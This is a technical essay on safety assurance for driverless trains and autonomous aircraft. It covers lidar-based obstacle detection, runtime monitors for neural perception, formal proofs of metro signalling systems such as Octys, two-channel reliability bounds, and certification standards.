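Driverless metros mostly keep people off the track with fences, tunnels and platform doors. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) reports that these metros have spread where the infrastructure is closed and controlled, while perception and assurance have held back driverless trains on open main lines. The barriers have to be built and maintained, and a railway can't fence off a level crossing that cars need to use.

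Lowering the train's speed makes detection much easier, though the train still depends on it. A train that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 1,600 metres to stop from 40 metres per second, but only 25 metres from 5 metres per second. Kampík's *ATO GoA3/4 in the Czech Republic* describes a Czech system that uses trackside sensors to detect obstacles on a level crossing in under 0.6 seconds and automatically limits approaching trains to 10 km/h. At that speed, the same train could stop in about 8 metres, but the limit delays passengers.

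### Detecting obstacles from their shape

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, so it measures distances directly. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) use one in *Perception Simplex* to check the neural networks of a self-driving car. They looked at four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, and in each the car had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored it. In one, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and so disregarded her. To avoid a collision, though, a car needs to know only how far away an obstacle is and which part of the road it blocks, not what the obstacle is.

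Their safety layer uses an existing algorithm that compares neighbouring laser beams. Suppose a lidar is mounted 2 metres above a flat road, with three beams that would reach the road 20, 22 and 24 metres ahead, and a box stands 21 metres ahead. The first beam reaches the road, the second hits the box 9 centimetres above the ground, and the third hits it at 25 centimetres if the box is that tall. The line from the first point to the second slopes at about 5 degrees, below the algorithm's 10-degree threshold, so the algorithm accepts it as road. The line from the second point to the third is vertical, so the algorithm marks an obstacle. At this distance it will detect any box at least 25 centimetres tall, but would mistake a 15-centimetre one for road.

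Bansal and colleagues prove conditions of this kind for sloping obstacles, sloping ground and noisy measurements. The conditions give a distance within which the lidar always detects an obstacle of a given height. If $D$ is that distance less a safety margin, $a$ is the braking and $L$ is the longest delay before the brakes act, the car can stop in time if its speed is no more than

$$v = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

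For a simulated car, this gives a speed limit of 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 km/h. That limit implies that the lidar can reliably detect the rear of a parked car only within about 21 metres, although its range is 100 metres. The calculation assumes a delay of 10 milliseconds, but the worst times that Bansal and colleagues measured for the safety layer's two steps add up to 48 milliseconds. With that delay, the limit falls slightly, to about 17.4 metres per second.

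Weather matters more. By their rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range from 100 metres to 10, which would lower the speed limit to about 12 metres per second. Dense fog cuts the range to 1 metre. The algorithm needs at least one beam to reach the road before the obstacle, and the lowest beam reaches the road 3.9 metres ahead, so in dense fog there is no guarantee at any speed.

The researchers tested the algorithm on recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars, using 16 clear-weather scenes with 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison confirmed that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had detected those too, and that most had failed to match because the labels in the recordings were larger than the real objects. If the 7,565 cases were independent, finding no misses would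 rule out, with 95% confidence, only a miss rate above about one in 2,500. The evidence is weaker than that because many of the cases show the same vehicle in successive frames.

In 2,400 simulated runs, a car approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances. When the researchers deleted the vehicle from the main software's detections, the outcomes below the speed limit were the same as when the car braked from the start. Above the limit, the car collided more often.

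The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and the proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from road. The safety layer also intervenes only when the main software has missed an obstacle. If that software detects a deer and drives into it anyway, perhaps to avoid a worse collision, the safety layer does not intervene. A detector guaranteed to work only at 21 metres is useless for a train that needs 1,600 metres to stop, though it could suit one moving slowly through a depot.

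### The taxiing demonstration

A neural network is easier to supervise on an aircraft on a runway than on a train, because a database can supply the runway's location. In 2020 Collins Aerospace and three research partners used this location data to supervise a neural network that steered a taxiing aircraft. They built the demonstration on a Boeing platform, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

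The network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline, and the steering follows that estimate. Four monitors watch it:

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted centreline by conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate, and to correct the GPS estimate |
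| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate | When both of the others are unavailable |
| Confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the network's training images | To help the aircraft resume after slowing or stopping |

The order reflects how quickly errors build up. A constant error of 0.05 metres per second in the sideways velocity shifts the estimated position by 1 metre in 20 seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the acceleration shifts it by 2 metres in the same time and by 18 metres in a minute, so the inertial monitor is useful only for short gaps.

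One component selects the most trustworthy estimate, and another determines whether the aircraft continues normally, slows down or halts. The team generated both from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. Like the switching rule for runtime assurance, the decision depends on both where the aircraft is and where it would come to rest. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some needless stops on the runway.

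To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These were individual runs, and Cofer does not report how often the monitors missed a danger or intervened unnecessarily.

The whole approach requires monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network, and Cofer asks whether engineers can define them. For taxiing, they probably can. Adding up GPS velocities takes a few lines of code, and stopping is a simple backup. The monitors don't need to steer well, only to detect when the aircraft is getting too close to the edge. But this works because the runway is fixed and its position is in a database. No database lists the people on a railway line, so a monitor would have to find them reliably,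 which is the same problem the network is meant to solve.

### Isolating the network on the same chip

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) protect the safety monitor from the neural network by splitting a single chip into two isolated parts. They do this with a hypervisor, a program that runs several virtual machines on the same hardware. One part contains the neural network, the camera and an internet connection. The other contains the monitor and the backup controller, and only this part can command the motors.

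The researchers tested this on a small rover in a corridor. The monitor uses only lidar distances, not the camera. As the rover gets closer to an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stops it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within the lidar's 0.1-second cycle. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's speed commands through the internet connection. The monitor cut the speed in the bends, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a collision.

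In a second test, balancing a pendulum, the controller has 4 milliseconds for each cycle, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976. If the network's output is late, the monitor can switch to the backup. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require the monitor to predict the pendulum's next state before accepting a command. They left out this prediction to save computing time, and its absence caused no trouble in their experiments. They also set the rover's speed limits by experiment, and its safety monitor runs on a stripped-down version of Linux, so the monitor is isolated but is not a formally verified kernel.

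### Bounding the error

The braking rule for runtime assurance already allows for a position error of at most $e$. If engineers could establish such a bound for a network, they could treat it like any other imprecise sensor. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a perception contract, which assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of readings that the network may give. It has two conditions:

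- Conformance: in every permitted environment, the network's reading is in $M(x)$.
- Correctness: whichever reading in $M(x)$ the controller receives, its response keeps the system within a safe invariant.

Suppose the contract for a car allows distance readings to be wrong by up to 5 metres. Engineers can prove that the controller behaves correctly when readings stay within that limit, using the same methods as for any other controller. But they have to test on data whether the readings stay within the limit, because that depends on the network and the weather and can't be proved.

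While driving, the car has only the reading and must infer the true distance from it. A reading of 50 metres means that the true distance is between 45 and 55, so the car acts as if the distance were 45. Miao and colleagues tested this in simulation on cars that used standard vision networks to follow other vehicles. In 45 scenarios where the original system had become unsafe, the correction kept 33 safe and made journeys only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the 12 failures to contracts that did not fully conform. The method uses another neural network to build its sets of possible states, so a verified kernel could not rely on them without checking them.

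Conformal prediction is a common way to get a bound from data. Engineers collect, say, 999 errors on test images, sort them by size and take the 950th as the bound. The error on a new image from the same conditions then has a 95% chance of falling within the bound. At ten images a second, an error still exceeds the bound every two seconds on average. A bound that failed only once in a billion images would need about a billion test images, and the same difficulty rules out testing as evidence for very reliable software.

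Bounds can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose a network estimates distances up to 200 metres, with an error of up to a tenth of the distance. A single bound for all distances has to be 20 metres, so a car 30 metres from an obstacle must assume the obstacle is only 10 metres away. If the bound can vary with distance, it is 3 metres at that range. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) searched for bounds that vary in this way and obtained tighter guarantees for a simple simulated car.

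Sometimes the analysis shows that the system is not good enough. Boeing required its taxiing network, TaxiNet, to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to TaxiNet's images and started the aircraft 5 metres to one side of the centreline. The probability that the aircraft was within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres was less than 90%.

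### Checking for familiar conditions

A network can be trained to output an estimate of its own uncertainty. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained one to locate the four corners of a runway during landing. On images like those in training, its uncertainty estimates were close to its actual errors. On unfamiliar images, a network may give a low uncertainty estimate even when its output is badly wrong, so they added a check borrowed from satellite navigation.

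The four corners give eight coordinates in the image. The aircraft's position and orientation are six unknowns, so two coordinates are left over for checking. The software finds the aircraft position that best fits the corners, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and compares the result with the corners it was given. When the researchers placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, no aircraft position fitted all four corners, and the check clearly separated these cases from normal ones.

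The check misses the error if all four corners are wrong in a consistent way, because they then match the runway as seen from another position. Valentin and colleagues note that this method cannot detect a fault with perfectly correlated errors.

Another option is to map in advance the conditions in which a network works. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, does this for two taxiing networks in a flight simulator. The first was better overall, but the second was less sensitive to dirt on the lens, so the monitor switches to the second when dirt covers a critical part of the image. If neither suits the conditions, a conventional fallback takes over. Such a map covers only the conditions someone thought to vary. If nobody simulated snow, the monitor may classify a snowy runway by its brightness and blur and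 approve a network that has never encountered one.

### Adversarial images

An adversarial image contains changes designed to make a network give a wrong answer. The changes can be too small for people to notice, or the attacker can place a printed patch in the scene.

A simplified network shows why small changes to an image can have a large effect. Suppose the network multiplies each of the image's 216,000 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights are equal in size but some are positive and some negative. If random noise moves each number up or down by one unit, most of the effects cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that all the effects add up, which moves the result about 465 times as far as typical noise. Tests with random noise, like those on TaxiNet, therefore provide little evidence about resistance to attack.

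| Approach | What an adversarial image can do | What still protects the system |
|---|---|---|
| Fences or reserved track | Nothing, if no safety function uses the camera | The barrier |
| Second sensing by lidar | Hide an obstacle from the network | The lidar, which measures the obstacle's shape |
| Bound on the error | Push the error past the bound | Nothing, because the bound describes ordinary images |
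| Check for familiar conditions | Give a wrong answer that passes the check | Only evidence from outside the image |

The runway check illustrates the last row. An attacker who can move all four corners together can make the network report a false position that fits perfectly.

Lidar has its own weaknesses. Bansal and colleagues' guarantee does not cover forged lidar echoes or objects that are extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent. Nesti and colleagues did not test adversarial images. Their rover's network steers by lidar distances and uses the camera only to recognise a marker at the end of the corridor, so forged echoes could mislead both the network and the monitor.

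An attacker can also make a network detect something that isn't there. If a train stops whenever its camera system detects a person, a picture of a person beside the track may be enough to stop it. A lidar that detects nothing on the rails can't safely override the camera unless engineers have proved that it would detect a real person at that distance.

### Driverless trains and aviation rules in 2026

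R2DATO's analysis of driving software left out obstacle detection by cameras, and the railway standards offer little help with it. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* finds that the prevailing European standards give no concrete route for using machine learning in train control. The German research project safe.trAIn reached a similar conclusion and considers conventional automation insufficient for detecting obstacles from a driverless train. The lidar results are consistent with this view because they cover much shorter distances.

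Recent trials have mostly run at low speeds. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) describes Dutch tests of driverless movements to and from sidings, in which the train consistently stopped at least 15 metres from obstacles. It slowed down for people near platform edges, and if the perception system failed, it braked and remained stopped until the system recovered. The perception system relied mainly on pairs of cameras, with detection ranges starting at about 50 metres in a shunting yard. With a 50-metre range, a train that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared and must stop 15 metres short of an obstacle could travel at up to about 21 km/h.

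The German project AutomatedTrain also aims to show that driverless depot movements are feasible, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026). Its test train brakes automatically for obstacles. On a second train, in ordinary service on the Stuttgart suburban network, a Bosch detection system runs in shadow mode, without control of the train, so engineers can compare its output with what happens on the line without risking false stops.

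A vision system may be approved by comparing it with a human driver, without proof that it detects every person. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, note that European rules allow a simplified approval if the system's functions and interfaces are similar to those of the driver it replaces. Few drivers could spot a person 1,600 metres away, so matching a driver is much easier than always stopping in time. To allow this comparison, they published 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times and distances to obstacles, across different speeds, obstacle sizes and colour contrasts. A network could match drivers' average performance and still fail in cases where no driver would, such as a person in unusual clothing, so the comparison needs to cover the kinds of mistake as well as their number.

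Aviation has got further with its rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover AI that learns from data, by supervised or unsupervised methods, and either assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2). EASA left reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. Both this article and Bailey's (2025) *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* report that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to bring the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. A neural network that taxis an aircraft without human supervision would fall outside both levels.

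## Judging the whole safety argument

Regulators approve whole railways and aircraft, so an assessor has to judge whether the proofs, tests and assumptions about the parts together show that the whole system is safe. The system can be dangerous even if every part meets its specification, because it may rely on a false assumption that no supplier had to check.

### Linking the software to the real train

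Alstom's URBALIS 400 is a communications-based train control (CBTC) system used on more than 100 metro and urban lines. Trains report their positions by radio to a trackside computer, the zone controller, which works out how far each train may go and sends back a movement authority. Alstom developed the zone controller's software with the B method and proved that the code, about 12,000 lines, matches its specification. Ter Beek and colleagues explain that these proofs could not establish that the specified algorithms keep trains safe.

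The zone controller calculates an envelope, a stretch of track that should contain the whole train, because it never has the train's exact position. If a train's front was at 1,000 metres when it sent its last report, the report is 2 seconds old and the train can travel at up to 20 metres per second, the front could now be at 1,040 metres. If the specification allowed for only 1 second of delay, code that matched it would end the envelope at 1,020 metres, and the train could extend 20 metres beyond it.

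Engineers from CLEARSY, Alstom and the University of Düsseldorf therefore built separate models in Event-B, an extension of the B method that can describe a whole system and its physical surroundings. These models have one set of variables for the real train and another for the software's values. The property to prove connects the two:

$$[\text{rear},\ \text{front}] \subseteq [\text{envelope start},\ \text{envelope end}]$$

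This proof needs assumptions about the real world, such as how fast the train can go and how old a report can be. In the example, the proof would fail until someone corrected the specification.

### The Octys proof

In 2010 the Paris operator RATP began fitting existing metro lines with Octys, a CBTC system whose parts can come from different suppliers. Trains mostly drive themselves, but a driver starts them and takes over in emergencies. RATP worried that the combined system could be unsafe even if every supplier met its requirements, in which case RATP would probably be responsible. It hired CLEARSY to look for a proof that the whole system was safe.

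Comptier, Déharbe, Molinero Perez and colleagues (2017), in *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System*, list the goals as no collisions, no derailments on uncontrolled points, no overspeeding, and passenger safety. The equipment shares the work as follows:

| Equipment | Duty |
|---|---|
| Interlocking | Moves and locks the points, and prevents head-on collisions and side collisions at points |
| Zone controller | Tracks the trains and sets movement authorities that keep them from running into each other |
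| On-board computer | Measures the train's position and speed, and keeps it within its authority and speed limit |

The interlockings were older than Octys, and the proof team did not have their detailed designs. The proof therefore assumes only that the interlocking is safe without Octys, then shows that each Octys function preserves that safety. To do this, it defines a protection zone for every train, the stretch of track that the train's own brakes will keep it within if nothing else changes.

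### A condition missing from the documents

When a track circuit fails, its section reads as occupied and traffic stops. Octys can keep trains moving because the zone controller also tracks them. With this backup switched on, the interlocking treats a section as clear if either the track circuit or the zone controller reports it clear.

The backup introduces a delay. A track circuit alone registers a train in about 0.2 seconds. With the backup, a section reads as occupied only when both the track circuit and the zone controller report a train, and the zone controller's report takes longer to arrive. If the delay were long enough, a train could leave one section before the interlocking registered it in the next. The interlocking would briefly have no record of the train and might release the points in front of it.

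Let $T_{\max}$ be the longest time the interlocking can take to register that a train has entered a section, and $T_{\min}$ the shortest time it can take to register that one has left. When the front of a train enters a new section, the rear must still travel the train's whole length to leave the old one. The interlocking therefore never loses the train if

$$T_{\max} - T_{\min} \le \frac{\text{length of the shortest train}}{\text{maximum speed}}$$

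Suppose trains are 75 metres long and travel at up to 20 metres per second, which makes the right-hand side 3.75 seconds. If $T_{\max}$ is 3 seconds and $T_{\min}$ is 0.2, the difference is 2.8 seconds and the condition holds. A 20-metre maintenance vehicle at the same speed would cover its own length in 1 second, so the interlocking could lose track of it for up to 1.8 seconds.

The argument also assumes that a section can't read as clear while a train is on it, that the interlocking registers every train within $T_{\max}$, that sections adjoin without gaps and that trains obey the speed limit. The full version allows for small gaps and for the ends of the train that a track circuit can't detect. The real Octys values satisfied the condition, but the design documents didn't include the condition or the reasoning behind it. An engineer could later have approved a slower radio link without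 realising that it affected the points.

Another part of the proof set suppliers a time limit for stopping a train when its route is cancelled. A signal turns red when a train passes it, but also when a dispatcher cancels the route in an emergency. The zone controller's information about the train is a few seconds old, so it may not be able to distinguish the two cases. Braking every time would disrupt normal service, but a train that doesn't brake after a cancellation could run onto points that the interlocking has released. The zone controller can delay braking, provided the train will still stop before the interlocking unlocks the route.

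Suppose the route unlocks 30 seconds after the signal turns red, the brakes take 2 seconds to act and the train needs another 15 seconds to stop. The zone controller may wait at most 13 seconds before braking the train. If the train passes the signal in the meantime, the interlocking detects it and keeps the route locked.

### Assumptions about staff

CLEARSY had earlier produced a similar proof for New York's Flushing line. *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification* (Sabatier and Burdy, 2013) describes the proof's main product as a "book of assumptions" in plain English, which names the experts who can validate each one. One assumption is that a driver who restarts a failed automatic train by hand will, until the next signal, drive slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see.

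Sabatier and Burdy give an example of how such assumptions can fail when a route is cancelled. The driver should stop at a red signal, and the interlocking should keep the route locked if a train has already passed the signal. But a train might stop with its cab just beyond the point where the driver can see the signal and its first axle just short of the next track circuit. If the dispatcher then cancels the route, the driver doesn't see the signal change and the interlocking doesn't detect that the train has passed it. The points could then unlock ahead of a train whose driver still believes the route is set. The remedy is to put the track circuit boundary very close to the signal.

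Another assumption in the book is "no forged messages", which is a substantial one given the weaknesses in ETCS authentication. Another is that the two axles used to measure speed never slip together. Someone must also estimate how often each assumption fails. If the proof needs 100 assumptions and the whole system may fail at most once in $10^9$ hours, each assumption may fail on average only once in $10^{11}$ hours, unless several must fail together to cause an accident.

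### What the proof teams checked

The Octys team worked from about a dozen long documents and met monthly with RATP and Siemens, which knew the system well. For each property, the engineers wrote an argument in ordinary language before building an Event-B model. They then removed each assumption in turn to confirm that the formal proof became impossible. If a proof still succeeds without an assumption that the written argument needs, the model has left something out.

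They also looked for requirements that the documents marked as safety critical but the proof never used. Such a requirement may be unnecessary, or the proof may not cover a danger. Finally, they read every section of the documents for functions that could bypass the proved mechanisms, because the proof cannot reveal functions missing from the model.

On the Flushing line, finding the safety argument and discussing it with the designers took about half the total effort. Formal modelling and proof took a third, and writing and checking the documents took the rest. Better automatic provers would therefore not reduce most of the work.

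The Octys proof was still unfinished in 2017. In May 2021, CLEARSY (2021) reported that its work had completed parts of the specification and produced a clear argument for the system's safety. The proof extends only as far as the suppliers' specifications, so RATP still needs evidence that each supplier's equipment meets them. CLEARSY's *Formal Proof Process for the Safety of a Signaling System* describes a second phase that checks each assumption against those specifications and the operating procedures.

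### The certificate for Atelier B

Atelier B checks these proofs. CLEARSY's *T2 certification for Atelier B* (January 2025) announced that the certification body CERTIFER had approved it for SIL 4 work, both for proving software and for proving properties of whole systems under EN 50129. Railway standards sort development tools into three classes, summarised in Reichl's *Formal Methods for Verification and Validation in Railway* (2016). T1 covers tools such as editors, T2 tools that test or verify, and T3 tools that produce code or data for the final system. A faulty T2 tool might miss an error in the code but cannot introduce one.

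CLEARSY sells Atelier B and is paid to carry out the proofs. Its *A world first* (2025) calls the system-level certificate a first and lists uses of the approach in Paris, in New York and on the Marseille–Ventimiglia main line. The certificate is evidence that the tool checks reasoning properly, but not that a driver will stop in time or that a maintenance vehicle is long enough.

### A complex channel and a possibly perfect one

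Assessors often need a failure rate, which a proof alone doesn't supply. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) propose a way to combine a complex, tested component with a simple, proved one. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim credibly that it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and far simpler.

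Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. A channel is perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain that B is perfect, so the assessor assigns a probability $p_B$ that it isn't. Let $p_A$ be the chance that A fails on a given demand, meaning an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. If B is perfect, the system can't fail. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that it fails whenever A does. Then

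$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

If A fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 1 in 10 million.

Multiplying the failure rates of two complex channels in this way would be wrong. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million demands, but they fail together once in 10,000 because the same demands are hard for both. Imperfection avoids this problem because it is a permanent property of B. Learning that B has a fault does not change the probability that A will fail on a given demand, provided that $p_A$ and $p_B$ are already known.

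### Objections to the bound

In practice, assessors don't know $p_A$ and $p_B$, and their beliefs about the two can be connected. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor has reason to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term $C$ for faults common to both channels:

$$C + (1 - C) \times p_A \times p_B$$

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for $C$. With the numbers above, the total is about 1 in 99,000, nearly all of it from $C$. Cutting the chance that B is imperfect from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would lower the total by less than 1%, so for a system like this, the assessor's time is better spent on shared requirements and sensors than on a stronger proof of B.

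Some of the later criticism came from Littlewood himself. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, argue that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels will not be independent. They also replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure chance so small that it makes no practical difference. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, avoid assuming independent beliefs by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. An assessor who is 95% sure that $p_A$ is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure of the same for $p_B$, can be 85% sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. This reasoning is safer, but a 15% doubt is large for a system whose failure could kill hundreds of people.

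A more basic difficulty is estimating $p_B$. Testing can support a value of $p_A$ down to about 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of $p_B$ between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but acknowledge nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. The 1 in 1,000 in the example is a judgement, and the precise-looking result depends on it.

### Counting false interventions

Where either channel can shut down the reactor, adding B also adds B's false interventions. An aircraft can't shut down, so Littlewood and Rushby extend the analysis to a main system with a monitor that triggers some other response. They bound the risk per hour by

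$$c_1(M_1 + F_A P_1) + c_2(M_2 + F_2 P_2)$$

The first half covers dangers that the monitor misses. Here $c_1$ is the cost of each miss, $F_A$ is how often the main system becomes dangerous, and $P_1$ is the chance that the monitor is imperfect at detecting this. The second half covers false interventions, where $c_2$ is the cost of each one, $P_2$ is the chance that the monitor can make them, and $F_2$ is how often they would occur if it can. $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the rates of failures caused by parts that the main system and the monitor share, such as sensors.

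Suppose the main system becomes dangerous once in 100,000 hours, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are both 1 in 1,000. If we ignore shared parts, the monitor misses a danger at most once in 100 million hours. If an imperfect monitor would intervene falsely once in 1,000 hours, false interventions happen at most once in a million hours, a bound 100 times as high as the one for missed dangers. The monitor's design is then balanced only if a false intervention does about a hundredth of the harm of a missed danger.

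American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, shows how harmful a flawed specification can be. In May 1997 the aircraft was stalling repeatedly and rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated roll rates that high as a sign of faulty data and triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. A proof of the monitor's code would not have helped, because the monitor had followed its specification exactly.

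Suppressing false alarms can also be dangerous. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel over Europe, although other tanks held plenty. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send commands to the pumps. A separate unit detected the low fuel level, but the warning system discarded that unit's signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably chose this rule to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

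### What the standards require

| Standard | Subject | What an assessor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50716 (2023) | Railway software | Methods, tools and separation of roles that suit the integrity level |
| EN 50129 (2018) | Electronic signalling systems | A safety case covering management, technical evidence, the effects of faults and the conditions of use |
| DO-178C (2011) | Aircraft software | Evidence for every objective at the software's level, with 71 objectives at level A |
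| DO-333 (2011) | Formal methods used under DO-178C | A sound method, justified assumptions and a clear account of which tests the proof replaces |
| ASTM F3269-21 (2021) | Runtime assurance in aircraft | A monitor, switch and recovery function trustworthy enough to contain the complex function |

EN 50129 fits system-level proof best because it requires the safety case to state the conditions that users must meet for the system to stay safe. The Octys condition on train length and the Flushing rule for restarting a train by hand belong in the safety case, where the operator can find them.

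None of these standards requires proof in every case. Bonvoisin (2016) notes in *25 years of formal methods at RATP* that EN 50128, since replaced by EN 50716, highly recommended formal methods at SIL 3 and SIL 4 but still allowed development based entirely on testing. An assessor can therefore ask developers to justify not using a proof, but can't reject their software only because it lacks one.

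DO-178C concerns whether software meets its requirements, and other parts of aircraft certification determine whether those requirements are safe. DO-333 lets developers replace some reviews and tests with proofs, but they must still test the program on the actual hardware. For runtime assurance, an assessor should also confirm that the monitor runs as often as the proof requires, as in the drone examples of Slagel and colleagues.

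Even the usual aviation target of one catastrophic failure in $10^9$ hours depends on assumptions. Littlewood and Rushby explain how it can be derived from a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft could fail catastrophically in 100 ways, each kind of failure must occur at most once in $10^9$ hours to keep the expected total across the fleet to no more than about one. With 10,000 aircraft each flying the same hours, the expected total would be about 100 if every kind of failure occurred at that maximum rate.

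### The assessor's checks

The accidents and incidents described so far suggest what an assessor should ask before accepting a safety argument.

| Question | Failure that shows why it matters |
|---|---|
| Does the proved or monitored property match the real danger? | The monitor on flight 903 mistook a real roll for bad data |
| Do the tests or proofs let a faulty sensor send any sequence of values, including during changes of mode? | Two short spikes defeated the A330's rules on Qantas flight 72 |
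| Can one event disable several sensors? | Water froze two angle-of-attack sensors on the A320 near Perpignan |
| Can a false signal reach the receiver by an unintended path? | A signal travelled through an equipment rack at Fort Totten and hid a train |
| Can the system distinguish missing data from an empty list? | Trains on the Cambrian line ran without their speed restrictions |
| Has someone checked the site's data against both the rules and the track? | A French high-speed train took points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 |
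| What can someone do with a forged message? | False radio signals stopped trains across Poland |
| Can the people who take over cope with the information they will have? | The crew of Air France flight 447 lost control after the computers rejected the airspeed data |
| Does anyone investigate warning signs in service? | Two near-collisions in 2005 preceded the crash at Fort Totten |

The assessor should ask for evidence in each case, such as a list of maintenance jobs that affect more than one sensor.

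Every software change needs a fresh review, even if it fixes a known fault. Airbus introduced the flaw behind the Qantas dives while correcting an earlier problem, and version L104 made A320 computers vulnerable in a way the previous version apparently had not. Developers should repeat the old tests, rerun the proofs on the new version, redo the analysis of hardware faults, and confirm that the version installed is the one they analysed.

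They should also review the list of assumptions again, which is one purpose of Sabatier and Burdy's book. An assumption can fail because of a change elsewhere. If RATP bought shorter trains, the zone controller's code could stay the same, but engineers would have to recalculate the Octys condition before running them.
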